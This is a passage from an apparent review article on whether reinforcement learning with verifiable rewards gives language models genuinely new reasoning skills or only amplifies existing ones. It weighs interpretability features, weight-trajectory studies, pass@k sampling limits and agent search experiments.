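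| After reinforcement learning | 76.0% | 61.4% |

On the school problems, a few examples in the prompt recover almost all of the gain from training, but on the harder competition problems in MATH-500 they recover only about a third, so training added something there that the examples did not. None of these studies examined the internals of a model that had learned a task it never solved before training.

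### Thirteen features that seem to appear from nothing

The main evidence for construction comes from *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026). The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on competition mathematics for 58 steps and saved a checkpoint every two steps. They fitted a temporal autoencoder with 24,576 features to the final model, then applied it unchanged to the earlier checkpoints. This type of autoencoder encourages some features to stay steady from one token to the next.

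They gave each feature a ReasonScore, which measures how far it favours words associated with reasoning:

score = (share of all activity on reasoning words) × *H*^α − (share of all activity on other words)

*H* runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the feature responds evenly to many groups of reasoning words. α sets how strongly *H* affects the score. Suppose a feature accounts for 0.3% of all feature activity on reasoning words and 0.1% on other words. If *H* is 1, its score is 0.002. If it responds to only one group of words, *H* is 0 and its score is −0.001.

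Thirteen features had scores close to zero in the first few checkpoints and clearly positive scores by the end. The researchers describe four of them:

- the phrase "The final answer is", followed by the boxed answer
- openings that break a problem into parts, such as "Identify the condition"
- the phrase "we can write" before a new equation
- verbs that announce a step, such as "test" and "using"

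They conclude that reinforcement learning built these behaviours from scratch. The first is an answer format, and the other Qwen study found that training strengthened answer formatting. The other phrases are common in mathematical writing, so the base model could surely produce them.

An active feature can also score near zero. A feature that accounts for 0.3% of activity on both reasoning words and other words scores zero when *H* is 1. If training then cuts its activity on other words to 0.1%, its score rises to 0.002, although it responds to reasoning words exactly as before. The researchers say the 13 features were barely active early on, but they plot the features' scores, not their activity. "Early" means the average of the first five checkpoints, at steps 2 to 10, so the comparison does not include the base model.

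### Can features fitted to one model show that something is new?

An autoencoder fitted to the final model learns the patterns that best describe that model. An earlier checkpoint may represent the same idea with a slightly different pattern, so the matching feature would respond weakly. Because the autoencoder keeps only the strongest features and sets the rest to zero, that feature could appear absent. A rise from zero can therefore mean that an existing representation changed. The autoencoder also misses any feature that only the early model had, so this method can't show whether as many features vanished as appeared.

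An autoencoder fitted to the starting model has the opposite fault, since it would have no feature for a pattern that arose later. Pooling all 13 checkpoints is fairer, but a pattern found only in the last one makes up little of the data and may not get its own feature. The pooled autoencoder also left 52% to 54% of the variation in activations unexplained, and that part could include something new.

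*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) fits a single set of features jointly to a base model, a copy with supervised fine-tuning and a copy with reinforcement learning. Supervised training produced many features found mainly in its own copy. Reinforcement learning produced far fewer and mostly changed the strength of shared ones, in both Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. This is the best internal evidence that reinforcement learning amplifies existing skills, though it still produced some features found mainly in its own copy.

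Even a new feature need not be a new skill. The sample-difficulty study also trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on easy, medium and hard problems, sorted by how many of eight attempts the base model got right. It counted the features that rose in only one of these runs:

| Training problems | Features that rose only in this run | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (all eight right) | 5 | 33.6% |
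| Medium (some right) | 4 | 38.1% |
| Hard (none right) | 35 | 31.9% |

The base model averaged 30.9%, so the run with the most new features improved accuracy least. The researchers find a clear meaning in five of the 35 features, such as words for implication and assumption, and think the rest are probably statistical artefacts.

The study used reasoning features as an extra training signal, which raised the average score on the five benchmarks from 36.7% to 38.4%. Two more correct answers on AIME 2024 account for over three quarters of that gain. The study did not run a direct test, which would be to switch off the 13 features and see what the model can no longer do.

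### Weights that move in a straight line

A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also show whether the model is still changing direction. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, a third group, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), tracked individual weights through 12 reinforcement learning runs on models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For each weight, they fitted a straight line to its values over the training steps and calculated *R*², the share of the weight's variation that the line explains.

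The median *R*² of the straight-line fits was between 0.73 and 0.87 in every reinforcement learning run, compared with 0.43 in a supervised run. A value that wanders at random with no trend averages about 0.44. The probabilities the models gave to a fixed set of answers also changed along nearly straight lines, and words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely.

The team ruled out a small learning rate, the choice of optimizer and earlier fine-tuning as causes. They attribute the pattern to noisy rewards. Because every token in an answer gets the same credit, much of each update is noise that later updates cancel, while the push towards whatever successful answers have in common accumulates. Adding artificial noise to supervised training raised its median *R*² from 0.43 to 0.58, which supports the explanation but is still below the value for reinforcement learning.

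A theorem makes the argument more precise. It says that a GRPO update stays close to

√(*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *v*

where *p* is the success rate and *v* is the average gradient of the starting model's correct answers. The direction is fixed at the start, and only the size of the push changes, from 0.5 at a success rate of 20% to 2 at 80%.

The weights follow a straight enough line during training that later weights can be predicted from earlier ones. The team used the weights at steps 0 and 300 to project a model at about step 900, and it scored higher on AIME 2024 than the model at step 300. They then alternated 20 steps of real training with a projection 100 steps ahead. After 180 real steps, the model scored over 38% on the same test, a level that ordinary training took 1,100 steps to reach.

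They infer that current methods mostly amplify the ways of reasoning that dominate early in training and do not search for new ones. They suggest that training would have to find rare successful answers and deliberately reinforce them to teach new skills, for example by using more rollouts or replaying old successes.

The measurements don't fully support this inference, because a steady change in weights can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a solution depends on one token whose raw score starts 8 units below the only alternative's and rises by one unit every 100 steps. The token's probability is 0.03% at the start, 1.8% at step 400, 50% at step 800 and 98% at step 1,200. The jump on the Manufactoria HAS problems could have come from weights that moved in a straight line throughout.

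The probability measurements also used answers that the starting model had written, so they show how training reweights those answers but could not reveal a solution that the starting model would never write. The theorem has a similar gap because it defines the direction of training, *v*, by the starting model's correct answers. If the starting model has no correct answers, *v* does not exist, so the theorem does not cover the tasks on which the case for new skills depends. The theorem also assumes that the model stays close to its starting point.

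## Are these skills new, or rare behaviour made common?

The strongest sceptical argument starts from the fact that when a model trains on its own answers, no reward can reinforce a correct solution that never appears among them. In July 2025, Wu and colleagues called this limit an "invisible leash" that ties a trained model to its starting model.

### The invisible leash

In its strict form, the argument is that reinforcement learning raises or lowers the probability of each answer by multiplying it, so a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. In practice, a tiny probability has much the same effect, because a solution that occurs once in a billion attempts will almost certainly not appear in a training run.

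Wu and colleagues give a proof for a single problem with a binary reward. Suppose training has to reach a certain success rate while moving the model's probabilities as little as possible, with KL divergence as the measure of movement. The best solution is

new probability = old probability × e^(β*R*) / *Z*

*R* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, β sets the strength of the push, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every correct answer grows by the same factor. With e^β = 999, for example:

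| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Common correct method | 0.09% | 45% |
| Rare correct method | 0.01% | 5% |
| Correct method with no probability | 0% | 0% |
| All wrong answers | 99.9% | 50% |

This equation expresses the sharpening view. The success rate rises from 0.1% to 50%, but the common method is still nine times as likely as the rare one, and the method that was missing is still absent.

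Real training does not follow the equation, under which the chance of solving a problem, and therefore pass@k, could never fall. In all eight of their comparisons between a trained model and its starting model, Wu and colleagues found more problems lost than gained. The first ProRL model gained 36 and lost 163, while chance alone would give about equal numbers. In training, a model learns from a few sampled answers per problem, and an update on one problem disturbs its answers to others. If such updates can make a model unable to solve a problem it could solve before, they might also enable it to solve one it couldn't, and the equation rules out both.

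The sceptical case also has experimental support. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same collection of mathematics problems, one by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised training. The table gives pass@256:

| Benchmark | Starting model | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.2% |
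| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |

The reinforcement learning copy beat the supervised copy on Minerva at one attempt, by 40.8% to 36.0%, but fell behind as the number of attempts increased. Its gains on AIME were one and two problems out of thirty. Supervised training can show a model solutions it would not have written itself, so the leash argument predicts the supervised copy's wider coverage.

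Wu and colleagues have softened their claim over time. *RL Grokking Recipe* cites their paper with the subtitle "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" and summarises it as arguing that RLVR cannot go beyond the base model's limits. The subtitle is now "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin", and Wu and colleagues accept that training can make a very improbable solution common enough to use.

### How training could reach an answer it never sampled

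A model uses the same network for every problem, so training on easy problems changes its chances on hard ones. If training makes the model more reliable at steps that a hard problem also requires, the gains multiply across those steps, as Wang, Li and colleagues found, and the model can learn to solve that problem without ever earning a reward on it. Prakash and Buvanesh trained a model only on small star graphs, and it solved large ones in this way.

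GRPO also draws each group of rollouts from the current model, so a solution that was too rare to sample at first can become likely enough to appear partway through a run. The Manufactoria runs drew 768 programs per step. If one program in a million is correct, a step has less than a 0.1% chance of including a correct one. If other learning raises the rate to one in a thousand, the chance is 54%. In the letter game of *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, shortcuts became common only after thousands of updates, once the model had improved at single contractions.

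The equation also assumes a binary reward. With partial credit, a model can earn some reward for the opening steps of a solution it has never finished. In a maze with a five-move path, a model that picks each move at random finds the path once in 1,024 attempts. If partial credit teaches it to get each of the first three moves right 90% of the time and the last two remain random, it succeeds about once in 22. Shen and colleagues rewarded correct opening moves in this way, and the test cases in Manufactoria give partial credit for programs. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that step-by-step checkers, theorem provers and simulations could supply partial credit in mathematics and science. But partial credit does not always help, since some Manufactoria problems stayed at zero despite it.

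Some of the evidence for a leash may also reflect how little training each problem gets in a large training set. According to *RL Grokking Recipe*, a hard problem can need hundreds or thousands of training steps, and a large mixed set reduces the training each one gets. With ProRL's 136,000 problems and 512 per step, the model meets each problem about 11 times in 3,000 steps and writes about 180 answers to it. In 1,000 steps on 742 Manufactoria problems, it writes about 1,000 answers to each. The hard problems in a mixed run may therefore stay unsolved because the model has barely practised them.

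### Why nobody can prove that a skill was absent

A language model converts its raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives each token a share in proportion to e^score. Because e^score is always above zero, every token has some probability, and so does every finite text, including any correct solution the model could write out. Wu and colleagues make this point themselves. The strict form of their argument therefore does not apply to the model's own probabilities, and the dispute is about how small the probability of a correct solution was before training.

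Sampling settings can, however, reduce a solution's probability to exactly zero. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a "top-p" of 0.95, so at each position the model chose only among the most likely tokens that together held 95% of the probability. Suppose a solution needs a token with a probability of 1%, and another token has the remaining 99%. The temperature setting cuts the needed token's probability to about 0.05%, and top-p then removes the token. With different settings, the model could produce the solution again.

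Without such a cut-off, a run of failures only puts an upper limit on the success rate. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* fails *n* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

| Attempts, all failed | Highest success rate still compatible |
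|---|---|
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 8,192 | 0.037% |
| About 3 million | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

Ruling out a success rate of one in a million on a single problem takes about 3 million attempts. At 72 attempts a second, the speed of the GPUs in the BroRL experiment, that is about eleven and a half hours.

Pooling attempts across problems gives a tighter limit on the average success rate, but not on the rate for each problem. The Manufactoria model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems. Those 12,800 failures limit its average success rate to about 0.02%, but its rate on any one problem could still be 2%.

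Larger samples also produce more false positives, an error that Wu and colleagues list among their limitations. Past a certain point, extra attempts mainly add these errors. If a checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a problem the model cannot solve has a 1.3% chance of appearing solved after 128 attempts and an 81% chance after 16,384.

A failed training run can narrow the range further. In the Manufactoria run that used a binary reward from the start, groups with no correct program left the model unchanged, so every program came from the starting model as long as none was correct. A hundred such steps amount to 76,800 failed attempts, which would put the average success rate below 0.004%. This weakens the reply that the model may have started at 0.01%, because at that rate a correct program would have appeared about every 13 steps and GRPO would have reinforced it strongly.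 The run's success rate stayed at zero, so the starting rate was probably lower than 0.01%, though not necessarily zero.

A pass@k curve that has levelled off is better evidence of a missing skill than a zero after a few attempts. On the dice puzzles, ProRL's starting model solved 48% of problems within 1,024 attempts, 54% within 2,048, 86% within 4,096 and all of them within 8,192, so it could already solve every problem, though some only rarely. On four-step mazes, Shen and colleagues' starting model solved 16.9% within 512 attempts and 17.0% within 1,024. Those figures fit a model that solves about a sixth of the mazes roughly once in 80 attempts and has almost no chance on the others. It could still have success rates far below one in a thousand on the remaining mazes.

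### Other reasons for a score of zero

A starting model can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the skill under test, such as the format of its answer. When Wu and colleagues tested ProRL's starting model, it wrote "561 = 3 × 11 × 17" where the required answer was only the right-hand side, and it put spaces between the letters of palindromes. They accepted such answers, so their comparison controls for format better than most.

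The starting model never solved a five-step maze, but the answer format or unfamiliar pictures may be part of the reason. When Shen and colleagues tested it on real maps, it sometimes found routes of more than ten steps. Learning the answer format is unlikely to explain all of the gains, because maze training also improved the routes on real maps. On trail maps, where 1.0 is the shortest route and higher scores are worse, the starting model scored 2.29, a copy with supervised training on the same mazes scored 1.90, and the model trained with reinforcement learning scored 1.47.

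A limit on answer length can also cause failures. On AIME24, ProRL's starting model wrote about 16,400 tokens per answer and the trained model about 7,800. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, the starting model would fail many problems by running out of tokens. Wu and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. In the letter game, by contrast, the hard problems are hard because of the tight limit.

Adding a few worked examples to the prompt helped one Qwen model on school mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did. The Manufactoria prompt includes only one very simple program. Testing the starting model with a solved pattern-matching problem added to the prompt would show whether it lacked the method or only needed a hint. This doubt mostly doesn't apply to the letter game, because its model was trained only on rewriting chains and has no written instructions to misunderstand.

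Earlier supervised training can teach a model a skill that is later credited to reinforcement learning, or suppress a skill it already had, as may have happened to Llama with the string functions. Pretraining a model from scratch, as in the letter game, rules out both possibilities.

The table compares the main claims of new skills on these points:

| Study and task | Starting model | Attempts per problem before training | Success before → after | Remaining doubt |
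|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RL Grokking Recipe*, Manufactoria HAS | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 128 | 0 → 100 of 100 problems | Few attempts; pattern matching is a standard method |
| Shen and colleagues, five-step mazes | Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct | 1,024 | 0% → 7.6% at one attempt | The model did worse than guessing, so it may have misread the task |
| *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, letter game, levels 4 and 5 | Small model pretrained from scratch | 1,024 | 0 of 32 problems → reliable within 16 attempts, by the researchers' account | Limit of 256 tokens; occasional shortcuts before training |
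| The same study, Boolean circuits | Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning | 1,024 | Few → 57 of 160 circuits within 16 attempts | Fine-tuning on single steps may have suppressed shortcuts |
| Yuan and colleagues, five nested functions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after fine-tuning | About 1,000 | Near 0% → about 25% within the same number | Fine-tuning may have suppressed nesting |
| Wang, Li and colleagues, chains of invented operations | Llama, Qwen and Gemma, 3 to 12 billion parameters | 128 | 0% → at least 12.5% per attempt on 22.6% of failed problems | Few attempts; some gains may be formatting |
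| Qu, mixed operations on digits | Gemma-3-1B after fine-tuning | 64 | 0% → 47.6% at one attempt | The model had solved 6 training problems beforehand |
| Wu and colleagues, graph colouring with 20 points | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4,096 | 0% → 88.1% at one attempt | The starting model solved 90.1% with all its attempts |

The last row shows how the others might change with more sampling. After 64 attempts per problem, the starting model in that row had solved only 18.7% of the colouring problems. The letter game is the only case where the researchers know everything the model saw before reinforcement learning, but its hard levels depend on a token limit. Manufactoria has the largest change and one of the smaller samples, although its failed binary run partly makes up for the small sample. On circuits, successes after training fall from 27 of 40 at the easiest level beyond the token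 limit to 4 of 40 at the hardest.

Qu's regimes set a less demanding test than requiring that a skill be entirely absent before training. If the model had mastered the parts but full solutions were too rare to sample, and training makes them recoverable, Qu counts the change as learning to combine skills. Qu notes that a solution found once in five attempts and one found once in 100,000 were both possible before training, but the rarer one is much harder to find through exploration.

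### Agents with more attempts or more searches

In an April 2026 study of agents, Zhai and colleagues tried to separate solving new problems from solving old ones more reliably. An agent can fail because it has too few turns in each attempt, as well as too few attempts. For example, finding the nationality of a film's director may take one search for the director's name and another for the nationality. If the agent can search only once per attempt, more attempts help little.

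Zhai and colleagues therefore measure PASS@(*k*, *T*), the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds with up to *T* rounds of searching per attempt. With *T* = 0, this is ordinary pass@k. They define capability expansion as the trained model solving a problem that the starting model cannot solve in any number of attempts. They define efficiency improvement as the trained model solving a problem more often on a single attempt when both models can solve it.

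They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions, using a binary reward, eight rollouts per question and up to five searches. Another copy learned from expert solutions to the same 200 questions. The test had 100 questions of each kind, with 64 attempts at each:

| Questions | Starting model solves | After reinforcement learning | Gained | Lost | After supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
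| Mathematics, no searching | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

The mathematics row is a control, because the training included no mathematics. Three problems still moved in each direction, so a handful of gains means little unless gains clearly outnumber losses. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split of five to one or better would happen 11% of the time for one kind of search question. For both kinds together, ten gains against two losses would happen about 2% of the time.

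Zhai and colleagues also point to how scores changed with the number of attempts. On questions with dependent searches, the starting model scored 36.3% at one attempt and the trained model 33.5%. The trained model overtook it at about four attempts and led by four points at 64. Sharpening normally gives the trained model a lead at one attempt that shrinks with more attempts.

More varied searching could explain this without any new skill. Over 64 attempts at a question, the trained model tried 45.5 different sequences of searches on average, compared with 40.1 before training. A model that varies its searches more will tend to be right less often on the first try but solve more questions at least once over many attempts. Raising the starting model's sampling temperature might have the same effect, and Zhai and colleagues list tests at other temperatures among the most urgent follow-ups.

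The trained agent did not learn to search for longer. Both it and the starting model stopped improving after two rounds, but the trained agent reached a higher level. To find the source of the gain, the team had one model answer from the other's search results. Swapping in either the trained model's searches or its reasoning changed accuracy by less than two points, within the margin of error of about four.

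Researchers in one study concluded that reinforcement learning expanded what an agent could do "via reweighting", which helped on questions where good strategies were present but rare.

A defender of the sharpening view would object mainly to the word "expanded", and the study's definition doesn't settle whether that word is right. With unlimited attempts, a model that gives every text some probability would eventually answer every question, so no training could count as expansion. The experiment instead allows 64 attempts, so a question can count as beyond the starting model even if the model could answer it about once in 22 tries.
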